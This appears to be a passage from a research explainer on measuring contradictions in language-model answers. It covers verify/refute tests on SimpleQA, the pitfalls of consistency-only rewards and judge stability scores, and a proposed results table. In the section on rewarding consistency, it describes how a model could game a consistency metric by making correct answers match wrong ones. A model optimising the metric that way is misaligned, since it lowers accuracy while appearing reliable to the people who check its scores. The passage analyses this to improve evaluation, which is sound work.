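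A model that verifies and refutes the same claim has contradicted itself, but the reason isn't always clear. On SimpleQA, with one style of prompt, GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the claims and almost never answered no to both requests. Claude models verified and refuted 19.6% and answered no to both requests for 30.4%. Allen and colleagues attribute such contradictions to conflicting knowledge in the model. The GPT models may instead tend to carry out whatever task the prompt sets, finding support when asked to verify and objections when asked to refute. Asking a model to verify both a claim and its opposite, without ever asking it to refute one, would help distinguish these explanations.

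The method can still help people decide what to check. In a medication-safety database with 712 automatically inferred statements, it flagged 92 conflicts, including a conclusion that opioids are not addictive.

### Why not just reward consistency?

A developer who trained a model only to avoid contradictions would reward it equally for removing errors and for making them consistent. The contradictory model from the beginning answered 100 pairs of questions and got one question wrong in 20 of them. It could reduce its contradiction rate to zero by correcting the 20 wrong answers, which would raise its accuracy from 90% to 100%, or by changing the correct answers in those pairs to match the wrong ones, which would lower its accuracy to 80%.

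Small changes to a prompt can have the same effect without training. When Imel and Qi presented evidence to Qwen as prose, its probabilities for opposite claims became more consistent, but its error increased. JudgeSense gives a perfect stability score to a judge that is wrong every time under both wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed the score this way because they measure accuracy separately, but this makes it unsuitable as a training target on its own.

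When an answer key exists, a developer can reward a pair of answers only if both are right. Without a key, contradictions are more useful for choosing which answers a person should check than for setting rewards.

### What to publish beside accuracy

The team should publish the number of pairs with both answers right, one wrong and both wrong. Suppose that 316 of its 400 usable pairs have both answers right and 20 have both wrong. The report could then look like this:

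| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% |
| Both answers right | 79% |
| Contradictory answers | 16% (95% interval: 9% to 23%) |
| Both answers wrong | 5% |
| Conflicts when the same prompt is repeated | 6% |
| Conflicts after neutral rewording | 9% |
| Pairs that reviewers rejected | 20 of 500 |
| Pairs without usable answers | 50 refused, 30 unreadable |
| Equivalent independent pairs | 108 |

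For a test that uses a judge model, the report should also include how often the judge agrees with people, with itself on identical prompts, and with itself when the prompt is reworded. For a test of concept misuse, it should give separate results for defining a concept, recognising examples of it and producing examples.

The team should also release every prompt and raw answer, with the settings and the exact model version. Other researchers could then regrade disputed answers, apply different filters or recalculate the uncertainty. They could also repeat the questions from the 20 pairs with two wrong answers ten more times to see whether the errors are stable.
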